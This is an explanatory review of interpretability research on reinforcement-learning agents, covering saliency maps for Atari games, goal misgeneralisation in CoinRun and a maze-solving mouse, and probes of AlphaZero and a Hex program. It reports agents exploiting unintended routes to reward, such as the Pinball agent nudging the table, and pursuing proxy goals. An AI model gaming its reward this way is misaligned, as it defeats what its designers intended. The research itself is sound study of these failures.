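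Lapuschkin and colleagues note that a real pinball machine would tilt after a few strong movements. The surprise therefore came mainly from the game, which allowed too much nudging, and any player who learned the trick could benefit from it. The heatmaps helped by giving the researchers a reason to look at how the agent played. A log of its actions would also have shown that it never pressed the flipper buttons, but someone would have had to think to check it.

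Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited pictures to test their heatmaps for an image classifier that appeared to recognise horses. The heatmaps highlighted a source tag in the corner of many horse pictures. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier became much less confident, and when they pasted one onto a picture of a Ferrari, its answer changed from "car" to "horse". They report no similar test for Pinball, such as erasing the flippers from the screen to see whether the agent played differently.

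Lapuschkin and colleagues also found a failure in Breakout that a loophole cannot explain. Late in one game, the agent lost the ball with its paddle partly hidden at the right edge. It needed to press the button for a new ball but kept trying to move right. The paddle could go no further, so the screen did not change, the network produced the same action from the same input, and the game stalled. The agent usually took a random action 10% of the time, so it would eventually press the button by chance. They blamed too little training on nearly empty walls, which would place the fault in the learned weights.

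To study the tunnel, Lapuschkin and colleagues trained six Breakout networks, saved each one at 200 stages of training, and showed every version the same screens. Relevance grew first on the ball and then on the paddle. After about 40 stages it began to grow on the cleared columns at the sides of the wall, which they took as a sign of strategic behaviour. They then repeated the analysis with gradient maps, which measure how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the output. The tunnel had no weight in these maps at any stage. They considered the relevance maps clearer, but those maps also fitted the strategy they expected. The two methods measure different things, so the disagreement does not prove either of them wrong, but a researcher's conclusion about the tunnel could depend on which map they made.

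### Putting the explanations to the test

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), Atrey, Clary and Jensen surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims about Atari agents that relied on saliency maps. Forty of these claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. In one of those three, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside it. The agent went past without eating the pellet.

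Other claims were hard to test, such as one that an agent playing Seaquest had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Researchers had also interpreted the tunnel in more than one way. Nikulin and colleagues, whose work is among the 11 papers with such claims, speculated that one of their agents had no concept of digging and "simply strikes wherever it has managed to strike already".

Atrey and colleagues proposed that researchers write explanations that an experiment could refute. A claim about a salient feature should state what the network has learned about that feature and what behaviour results. They then tested three such claims with Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers change the game's state and then draws the new screen, whereas blurring a screen produces a picture the game would never show. For each test they made blur maps, gradient maps and maps made by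 hiding one object at a time.

The first claim was that an agent had learned to identify a partly completed tunnel and manoeuvre its paddle to hit the ball there. If so, the researchers argued, the tunnel should stay about equally salient when they moved it. Instead, it became less salient when they shifted the bricks left and more salient when they shifted them right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, and they tried mirror images of the scene. The original pattern did not return in any of these versions. The tunnel's salience depended heavily on its position, so it could not be a sign of a general ability to recognise tunnels.

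The second claim concerned Amidar, a game in which the player must travel every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Amidar is deterministic, so the same route always produces the same scores, and an agent could use the score to keep its place in a memorised route. The researchers reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected how many points the agent earned, usually because it died early, but the displayed score stayed about as salient as before.

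Across the four changes, the correlation between the change in points and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274 for the maps made by hiding objects. In the main text, all but one of these correlations are reported as statistically insignificant, but a table in the appendix lists p-values below 0.001 for three of them. Significant or not, the correlations are weak, so the map was a poor guide to how badly the agent would play.

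The third claim was that enemies in Amidar were salient when they came close because the agent had learned to spot and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues had noticed this pattern while watching the maps. They then measured it over 1,000 frames and found no consistent relation between distance and saliency in the maps made by hiding objects. In the maps made by blurring, closer enemies were slightly more salient during normal play, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32, but this mostly disappeared when the researchers changed the enemies' positions.

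None of the three claims held up as stated, but a weaker version of the second did. Changing the displayed score made the agent play differently, so the network did use the score, as the map indicated. It is still unclear whether the network used it to follow a memorised route, because strange numbers might also disrupt a network trained only on scores that rose normally.

The tunnel experiment shows that the bright patch on the saliency map does not establish a general skill at aiming, but it leaves open whether the agent had some of that skill. Atrey and colleagues used a different learning algorithm from DQN, so they did not test DeepMind's original agent. They measured how salient the moved tunnel was, but did not report where the agent sent the ball. Their Amidar test showed that behaviour can change while saliency stays the same. The reverse may also be possible, in which case an agent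 might aim at a moved tunnel even though its saliency map looked different.

### What a map can support

Blurring part of a frame is a small causal intervention. It supports the claim that the network's output was sensitive to those pixels in that frame. A claim about strategy covers much more, including what the agent would do in other game states, so testing it requires changing the state and recording the agent's behaviour. For the tunnel, researchers could start many games with gaps in different parts of the wall and count how often the agent sends the ball towards them.

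The same applies to Greydanus and colleagues' claim that their Pong agent had overfitted to one opponent. The agent won over 95% of its games, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, its map showed little response to anything except its own paddle, so they inferred that it was executing a memorised series of moves. Playing it against a different opponent would test this directly, and researchers later altered Pong to see what agents had learned.

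Maps can still be useful for deciding what to test. In Ms. Pac-Man, Greydanus and colleagues noticed that several weak agents did not respond to the ghosts. This led them to examine the reward, and they found no penalty for being caught by a ghost. They could confirm this from the scoring, but they did not report retraining the agents with a penalty, so the link between the missing penalty and the poor play is still a reasonable guess.

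A more basic check is whether a map depends on what the network has learned. Researchers can replace the learned weights with random ones, one layer after another, and make a new map each time. If the map hardly changes, it mostly reflects the picture or the method. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such a test on five methods that alter the image. The maps from all five depended on the learned weights, but those from one called Noise Sensitivity, apparently the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, depended on them only a little. That is a reason for caution about the blur maps of Breakout, although the hint-pixel test shows that they can pick out something learned.

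Newer work also tries to measure maps instead of picking out striking frames. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses relevance propagation to follow how agents' maps change during training, and repeats its key results with gradient and perturbation methods. This makes the results less likely to be an accident of one method, which was a real risk with the six Breakout networks. But even if every method marked the tunnel, researchers would still have to move it and watch where the ball went. The paper also cites an earlier finding that Atari agents' maps grew closer to where human players look as the agents improved. That is a correlation, and the Pinball agent shows that a high score does not require a humanlike map.

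## Agents that learned a different goal, 2020 to 2025

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, researchers moved the object that the agent had learned to collect, a kind of test still needed for the Breakout tunnel. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies, saws and lava to reach a coin. It earns points only by collecting the coin, which gives 10 points and ends the level. A program generates a new layout for every level, but in the standard game the coin is always at the right-hand end.

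Two different goals would therefore lead to the same behaviour in training:

| Goal the agent may have learned | Training levels (coin at the right-hand end) | Changed levels (coin somewhere else) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Runs to the end and earns 10 | Goes to the coin and earns 10 |
| Go to the right-hand end | Runs to the end and earns 10 | Runs to the end and earns 10 only if it touches the coin on the way |

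When two goals earn the same reward in every training level, a developer cannot tell from the score which one the agent has learned, and more levels of the same kind would not help. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent in a changed environment still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward, and so earns little of the intended one. In specification gaming, by contrast, the agent earns a high reward. The paper also distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies, gets stuck or does nothing useful.

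### Features for coins and saws

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined a CoinRun agent in unusual detail. The agent failed only about one level in 200. Its network took one small image at a time as input and produced a policy and a value estimate. Because the coin was the only source of reward, the value estimate in effect estimated the agent's chance of reaching it, discounted slightly for delay.

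Each layer of such a network contains multiple channels, each a grid of numbers that respond to the same visual pattern in different parts of the image. Hilton and colleagues studied the third of the network's five image-processing layers. They first calculated how much each number in the layer raised or lowered the value estimate, by increasing the layer's activity in steps from zero to its actual level and adding up each number's effect. They then collected these contributions from a few thousand screens and used a standard mathematical method to group channels that contributed together. Finally, they looked at the parts of the screens to which each group responded most strongly and named the groups by hand. One group responded to coins, another to saws and a third to enemies moving left.

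The names could have been wrong, so the researchers tested two of them by editing the weights. If v is the direction in the layer's activity that corresponds to saws, and a is the activity at one place in the image, the edit replaces a with

a′ = a − (a · v / ‖v‖²) v

For example, if v is (1, 0) and a is (3, 2), the edited activity is (0, 2). The next layer receives everything except the part that signalled a saw. Hilton and colleagues then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and counted what had killed it:

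| Version | Killed by a saw | Killed by an enemy moving left | Killed by an enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original agent, saws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

These edits are much better evidence than a saliency map, because the researchers correctly predicted which hazard would become dangerous. Deaths from enemies moving right also rose, perhaps because enemies can turn round. But removing the saw feature did less harm than making the saws invisible, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them. The researchers reported no edit of this kind for the coin feature.

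### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 standard levels, then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random but reachable place. The agents still avoided the hazards, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

A success rate alone may not show that an agent has learned a different goal. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports a similar experiment in which the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible and could only be touched by accident. Their agent missed it a little less often than that, so it may not have ignored the coin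 completely.

A small change in training made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent was much less likely to run past it in the test. A reader who commented on their results put the reduction at about two thirds. The difference in reward that produced this was tiny. Suppose an agent that always runs to the end survives every level and touches a moved coin 55.5% of the time. Its average reward per level is

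0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 0.555 × 10 = 9.91

An agent that always collects the coin would earn 10, less than 1% more. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the original result and found another remedy. When they spread the coins over the last 20% of each training level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

By the rough check for learned weights, the surprise came from training, because different training levels changed the behaviour while the reward stayed the same. A developer could have seen from the levels alone that the coin never moved and that the goal was therefore ambiguous, but not which goal the agent had learned. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The reward had been equally compatible with colour and shape,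 so the researchers had to run the test to find out which one the network had learned.

Describing the CoinRun agent's goal as "go to the right-hand end" was still ambiguous, because the agent might have been heading for the tall wall beside the coin or simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time, yet its value estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy and the value estimate came from the same network, but each had learned a different substitute for the coin.

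### Had the feature study foreseen the failure?

jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, tested the network that Hilton and colleagues had published. It also ignored the moved coin unless it ran into it by accident. The 2020 study had found a feature that detected coins and raised the value estimate, but had not predicted this.

One reason is that the researchers had mainly explained the value estimate, which forecasts success, whereas the agent chooses its actions from the policy, so a coin can raise the estimate without attracting the agent. Another is that the coin and the wall always appeared together. Hilton and colleagues had noticed this problem and pointed out that if the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of a level comes into view, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the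 coin and subtract 1 for the wall. By the same reasoning, it could add 2 for the wall and nothing for the coin. All three networks would give the same estimates in ordinary levels.

Their article also contains a possible hint that the coin feature depended on its surroundings. The value estimate once rose from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. The shape was next to a wall, as the coins were in training.

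When jbkjr and Langosco repeated the analysis on levels with moved coins, the coin generally no longer raised the value estimate. Several features now responded to coins, but some also responded to saws or coloured ground. Hilton commented that the agent was undoubtedly best described as trying to get to the end of the level. He also cautioned that the test levels came from a slightly different version of the game, and that the two researchers had selected new features from the changed levels, so the old coin feature might still have been active but too weak to be selected.

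A standard test of generalisation would not have revealed the problem either. Hilton and colleagues trained two networks on 100,000 levels each. Both completed over 99% of unseen levels, which had new layouts but still had the coin at the end.

### The mouse and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues had also trained 15 networks to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. The mouse always started at the bottom left. The first network was trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner, the second with it somewhere in the 2 × 2 squares nearest that corner, and so on up to 15 × 15. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied the fifth network, which has 3.5 million weights. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

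Alex Turner, who supervised the project, had the team write down forecasts as they worked. He explained in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, written under the name TurnTrout, that this was meant to reduce hindsight bias and show the team when they really were surprised. He also invited readers to answer the questions before seeing the results.

Three people who published predictions gave probabilities of 10%, 10% and 0.5% that the network would have a single goal that it planned to reach. They gave probabilities of 10%, 15% and 35% that hand-editing at most 0.01% of the network's activity could send the mouse to a range of chosen places, although one of them had already talked to the team about its results.

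Turner correctly predicted that the mouse's choices would depend partly on its straight-line distance from the cheese. An ideal mouse's choices would depend on the number of steps to the cheese but not on the straight-line distance, because each step of delay slightly reduced the value of the reward. In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner divided, the mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when it was fewer steps away, closer in a straight line, or nearer that corner. A statistical model based on these three distances was right 82.4% of the time about whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would.

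Other expectations were wrong. In their blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the team wrote that they had expected one goal for the cheese and one for the corner, and had dismissed mazes where the mouse went to neither as exceptions. They later decided that this was a mistake and that the mouse's goals were richer. They had also expected the mouse to choose the cheese more often when the paths divided close to the corner. Their statistical model showed the opposite once it accounted for the other distances, and they wrote that this confused them.

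### Redirecting the mouse

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a grid of 16 × 16 numbers. One researcher looked through them and noticed that channel 55 had positive numbers where the cheese was and negative numbers elsewhere. When the team moved the cheese, the positive numbers moved with it. The team found eleven channels that followed the cheese in this way.

To test whether the network used this information, Mini and colleagues replaced the activity of the eleven channels with activity recorded in a different maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move where the paths divided in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore influenced the choice mainly through the position of the cheese. The changes in the first case suggest that they also carried something else, and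 a second test that averaged over every square of the maze found a smaller difference between the two cases.

The team then changed just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers (0.003%), setting a value in channel 55 to +5.5 at a place where there was no cheese. The mouse often walked to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This edit was much smaller than the one the three forecasters had considered unlikely to work. It worked more reliably for places near the path to the top-right corner, and the mouse sometimes ignored the false location, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

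To measure the effect, the researchers used the average probability of a correct step along the direct path to the chosen square:

P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × π_t)^(1/t)

Here π₁ is the probability of the correct first step, π₂ that of the second, and t is the number of steps. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, P averaged 0.647 when the team edited channel 55 and 0.695 when it edited all eleven channels. These averages make the team's control of the mouse look better than it was. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk the path without a wrong step only 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% at 0.695. It could also make a wrong step and recover. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese that the team had not found.

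The team also found a way to make the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese. They recorded the layer's activity with the cheese present, subtracted the activity for the same maze without cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector while the mouse moved through the maze had the effect, but adding it did almost nothing. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. This suggests that the edit mostly hid the cheese from the rest of the network rather than weakening the network's tendency to seek it.

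### Pong without an opponent

A network may also rely on a cue that works only in training. In Atari's Pong, a computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes a home-made version with two opponents. The first always followed the ball, and the second moved at random whenever the ball was travelling away from it. The results suggested that agents trained against the first used its paddle as an extra cue to where the ball was.

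Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested Pong more directly. Their DQN agents completely outplayed the usual opponent. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the network highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the agents had learned the sensible strategy of sending the ball past the opponent. But when the researchers hid the opponent, which should make the game no harder, the agents could no longer return the ball. They did rely on the opponent's paddle, as the maps indicated, but the obvious explanation for this was wrong.

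Delfosse and colleagues compare this failure to CoinRun. However, it is closer to a capability failure by Langosco and colleagues' definition, because the agent stopped playing competently and did not pursue anything else. Hiding the opponent's paddle also produces a screen that never occurred in training, which could disrupt the network for other reasons. A visible opponent that moved independently of the ball would better test whether the agent used the opponent's paddle to locate the ball.

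Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran a broader set of tests in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Most earlier studies of whether agents cope with change had made the games harder, which also lowers people's scores. Blüml and colleagues instead created simpler versions of Atari games, in a collection called HackAtari. Agents trained on the original games did far worse on the easier versions, but people did not. The drop occurred with several learning algorithms and network designs, not just DQN. Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The drop is good evidence that the agents had not learned the games as people do, but identifying the shortcut an agent used requires a more specific test for each game.

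### Habits or goals?

The word "goal" may overstate what these networks learned. The CoinRun policy may have learned only habits, such as moving right and jumping before a saw, with no record of any destination. The wall experiment fits this description well, because the agent kept moving right past the place where every training level ended.

jbkjr and Langosco use the word in a weaker sense. They describe the agent as if it had a goal because this is a useful way to predict its behaviour, an approach that philosophers call the intentional stance. In this sense, "go right" was a better description than "collect the coin" because it correctly predicted what the agent would do in the changed levels. A set of habits can count as a goal on this view if it keeps producing the same result in new circumstances.

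Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to measure the difference. It compares two explanations of a path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), added up over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), added up over possible fixed rules d

Each η is the probability given to a goal or rule before seeing the path. If p_agent is larger, the path counts as goal-directed. The researchers tested this on paths they had generated on a 20 × 20 grid to imitate the two kinds of failure. The probability of goal-directed behaviour was 0.9999 for paths that led to the place where the goal used to be, and 0.0674 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The researchers did not apply the measure to the CoinRun agent, and they say the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

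The maze agent is harder to explain as a set of simple habits. Only one direct route connects any two squares of a maze, and the route to the top right may start by going down or left. A mouse that merely preferred to move up and right would get stuck in dead ends. When the researchers wrote a false cheese location into one channel, the mouse often went there, so at least part of the network could steer towards a place they chose. But the eleven channels may only encode where the cheese is, and the experiments did not find what makes the mouse go there.

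Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues. If a network has enough such goals, each active only under certain conditions, they may differ little from habits. Langosco and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own agents, and say that their work does not show that a network has learned an internal process of optimisation.

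## Searching AlphaZero for chess concepts, 2021 to 2026

The researchers who studied the maze network knew to look for a record of the cheese because the mouse had been trained to reach it. Chess gives researchers far more to look for, because players have spent centuries naming features of a position and programmers have written code that measures many of them. AlphaZero learned without human games, so if its network computed any of these features, it must have learned to do so through self-play.

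*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* describes how Thomas McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind and Google Brain searched AlphaZero for chess concepts. They worked with Vladimir Kramnik, who was world champion from 2000 to 2007.

### How the probes worked

The team defined a concept as any rule that computes a number from a position. For example, "has both bishops" gives 1 or 0, and mobility gives a score for how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. Many of the concepts came from the evaluation code of Stockfish 8, and the researchers wrote another 116.

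AlphaZero's network passes each position through 20 layers, and each layer produces 16,384 numbers. To find out whether a layer carried a concept, the researchers took up to 100,000 positions from human games, computed the concept's value c in each with ordinary code, and recorded the layer's activity z. They then fitted a linear probe,

g(z) = w · z + b

by choosing the w and b that minimised

(1/N) Σ (w · z_n + b − c_n)² + λ (‖w‖₁ + |b|)

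The first part is the probe's average squared error over the N positions. ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the probe's weights. Penalising this sum pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe predicts the concept from a small part of the layer. λ sets the strength of the penalty. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe also maps its output to a value between 0 and 1.

The researchers tested each probe on 30,000 new positions. For concepts with a range of values, they scored it by

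r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. The researchers repeated this for every concept at every layer, using copies of the network saved at different points during a million training steps.

They also fitted the same kind of probe to the network's input, and tested whether a probe could predict random numbers in place of a concept. If a probe can predict a concept just as well from the input, its success in a later layer is little evidence of what the network has computed.

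### One concept through training

One of the more complex concepts was Stockfish's total score for a position. For the first 16,000 training steps, the probes could hardly predict it. Their accuracy then climbed, and by 64,000 steps r² was above 0.75 after ten layers. The improvement levelled off at about 128,000 steps. A second training run gave very similar results for the concepts as a whole.

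This is limited evidence of shared concepts, because Stockfish's score and AlphaZero's value estimate both indicate who is winning and would agree about many positions even if the two programs judged them by different features. Narrower concepts are more informative. The probes could detect from the trained network whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and did so more accurately in later layers. This suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead without search, a possibility that later studies examined more directly.

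The probes were less successful with other concepts, many of them about pawns. Their accuracy for threats in general peaked in an early layer and then dropped sharply. The network may have used this information and then discarded it, or it may have re-encoded it.

The researchers also examined the positions where the probe had most badly mispredicted Stockfish's score. In twelve of them the prediction was too favourable to White, and in all twelve White could take Black's queen. Many were halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore the pending capture because its search automatically looks further when pieces are about to be taken. AlphaZero's search has no such rule, so its network needs to take the capture into account. The disagreement therefore came from how people had designed the two searches, although researchers found it only by looking inside the network.

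### Readable but perhaps not used

The main objection to any probe is that the network may not use what the probe can read. McGrath and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured correlation "and not causation in any forms". The probe may also be detecting something that tends to accompany the concept instead of the concept itself. Testing it on new positions doesn't rule this out, because the two may occur together there as well.

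Researchers could test whether AlphaZero uses a concept by changing that concept in a position and seeing whether the move changes. This is difficult in chess because concepts depend on one another. For example, a queen is pinned if it stands between its own king and an enemy rook. Moving the queen out of danger would expose the king to check, so changing whether the opponent can take the queen changes other facts too. Researchers could instead edit the network's activity, as others later did with a network trained on Othello moves, but McGrath and colleagues warned that this might produce activity that never occurs in play.

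They did compare concepts with the network's output. They fitted a formula that predicted AlphaZero's value estimate from a few concepts measured on the board:

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b)

Here c is the list of concept values, and tanh keeps the answer between −1 and 1. When c contained only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights settled after about 128,000 steps near the piece values that beginners learn. With broader concepts, material began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility followed at 32,000 or later.

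This suggests that the traditional piece values reflect something about chess and not just human habit. But the formula leaves out what happens inside the network, and a concept can have a large weight only because it correlates with whatever the network uses. Average weights also can't explain an individual sacrifice, which depends on something particular to that position.

### What Kramnik saw in the games

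Before Kramnik saw the other results, the researchers gave him random samples of 100 games between successive versions of AlphaZero. He thought the version from 16,000 training steps valued the pieces only crudely, while the one from 32,000 valued them soundly. In his view, the version from 64,000 steps handled king safety better, and the one from 128,000 could sometimes accept a sacrifice, survive the attack and win with the extra material. His description, which came from watching play rather than analysing the network's activity, agrees well with the formula for the value estimate.

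Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero had learned tactics, which win material or force checkmate within a few moves, before slower positional play. To test this, he chose ten tactical openings and ten positional ones, and the team had each pair of versions play 1,000 games from each set. Doubling training from 32,000 to 64,000 steps raised AlphaZero's rating by 365 points in the tactical openings and 343 in the positional ones. The next doubling raised it by 152 and 123. These differences are small and might not have appeared with other openings.

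AlphaZero's opening moves also developed differently from human players'. Nearly all recorded games from before 1800 begin with the king's pawn advancing two squares, and people tried more alternatives over time. AlphaZero began with all 20 first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. Most of this narrowing happened quickly. Between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, the policy's combined probability for four standard replies to the king's pawn opening rose from about 20% to 80%.

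AlphaZero's preferred reply to the Ruy Lopez, an opening that players have studied for centuries, depended on the training run. Two runs gave the Berlin defence, which Kramnik had made fashionable, a probability of about 90%. Two others gave it less than 8% and preferred the traditional pawn move to a6. The game, reward and search were the same in all four, so by the rough check for learned weights, the preference came from training. The two defences are about equally good, and the random start apparently determined which one AlphaZero preferred, so Kasparov's claim that its style reflected the truth about chess does not explain this choice.

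### Hex: knowing a pattern and playing it

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) used both probes and tests of play to study an AlphaZero-style program for Hex. In this game, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Players learn patterns such as the *bridge*, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of those cells, the player can still connect the pieces by filling the other.

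For each of nine patterns, the researchers made 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some with its pieces scattered. They trained linear probes on the network's activity to tell the two kinds of board apart. As a control, they shuffled the cells of every board in the same way, which preserved the information but destroyed the patterns that matter in Hex. They then subtracted probe accuracy on the shuffled boards from probe accuracy on the unshuffled ones.

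To test play, the researchers built positions that the program would lose unless it used the pattern. In the bridge test, for example, the opponent played into one of the two empty cells, and the program had to reply in the other. By the end of training, the program could use all the patterns that help a player connect.

The program began to improve at these tests about halfway through training, before the probes did. The full program with search also started passing them before the policy network alone did. Lovering and colleagues concluded that search seems to discover the patterns first, and that the network learns them as it trains to match the search's choices.

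However, a search that looks a couple of moves ahead can find the reply in a bridge even if the network has no representation of bridges, so passing the test early is little evidence of what the network had learned. The network may also have represented the pattern early in a form the probes could not detect. Lovering and colleagues did not check whether the program misplayed the boards on which the probe failed, and they did not alter the network's activity. They noted that a program could pass all the tests of connecting patterns by learning something more general, such as how to interrupt an opponent who is about to win.

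A pattern was easiest to read from the final layers when completing it would win immediately, and from the middle layers when it would help only later.

The program did worse with *dead cells*, which cannot affect the result no matter who fills them. Even at the end of training, it wasted moves on them in 25% of the tests. It may not have recognised these cells, or the wasted moves may not have affected the result, as with AlphaGo's apparently careless move 167. Testing the program on positions where a single wasted move loses would help to show which explanation is right.

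### Looking for concepts without names

A probe can find only what researchers already know how to measure. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023 preprint, later published in *PNAS*), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find concepts in AlphaZero that chess players did not have. They began with positions where two versions of the program from late in its training, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves.

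In each position, AlphaZero's search had explored a line of play that it favoured and others that it rated lower. The researchers assumed that some concept explained the choice and that a direction v in a layer's activity represented it. They looked for the v that would

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ at every step t

where z_t⁺ is the layer's activity t moves into the favoured line and z_t⁻ the activity at the same point in a worse one. For example, if the activities are (3, 1) and (2, 4), then v = (1, 0) works because it gives 3 for the favoured line and 2 for the other. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. As printed, a v made entirely of zeros would also satisfy the condition, so the working version presumably required a positive gap. To reduce the chance of finding a meaningless direction, they compared the favoured line with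 several worse ones.

The search produced many candidate concepts, some of which represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The researchers therefore tested whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained it to match the final version's policy on some of the examples and tested it on others. Training a student on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead helped much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

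To test for novelty, the researchers recorded the network's activity in 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They then tried to reconstruct each concept's direction from the main patterns of activity in each set. A concept passed if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, however many patterns the researchers used. This test removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates survived both filters.

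The novelty filter measures what people know only indirectly. It compares how AlphaZero's network responds to two sets of games, but a strong player may understand an idea that rarely appears in the games. The filter therefore doesn't provide enough evidence to call the surviving concepts superhuman knowledge, as Schut and colleagues do.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers also moved a layer's activity slightly towards a concept's direction and checked whether the policy solved more puzzles on that theme. It did, especially for directions that had performed well in earlier tests. This addresses the objection to ordinary probes, because the direction affected the move. The puzzles covered strategic themes that people had already named, so the experiment supports the method but does not show that the newly discovered directions had the same effect.

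### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the new concepts to four grandmasters, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. Each player first attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They were then shown AlphaZero's preferred move and some of its calculations for the same puzzles, before attempting new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

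The paper reports the scores as percentages. The counts below follow from the number of puzzles each player saw.

| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

One puzzle shows what the players were meant to learn. A grandmaster moved a bishop directly to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which would provoke Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then planned to retreat to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king and, in one line, allowed White to sacrifice the queen. The grandmaster, who called AlphaZero's move "clever", had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept beforehand and solved two of the four new ones afterwards.

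Another concept involved giving up material to gain space. One player found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles on this concept but rejected it in a later one. Some players also mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different move, which counted as wrong.

Together the players improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Luck alone would rarely produce such a large gain if the puzzles were independent and equally hard, but they came in groups of four on the same concept, and the researchers say their difficulty may have varied. The first player started at zero and so could not have got worse, and the fourth improved by one puzzle.

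All four players received the teaching, so there was no control group to show how much they would have improved without it. They might have done better because the later puzzles were easier, or because they had learned to look for odd, quiet moves in general. When the researchers taught the student networks, they controlled for this kind of problem by training some on random positions. A similar control for people would be a group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test. The study is promising evidence that strong players can learn something from AlphaZero's choices, but it does little to show that they learned the particular concepts.

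### A game with a known answer

In chess, nobody has a full list of the ideas a strong network should contain, so it is hard to tell whether a search for them has succeeded. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, used a much simpler game in which they knew what ideas to look for. In their version of the Game of Hidden Rules, an agent sorts nine objects into four buckets. One of two hidden rules determines the correct bucket for each shape, and no shape has the same bucket under both rules. The agent learns only whether the game accepts each move.

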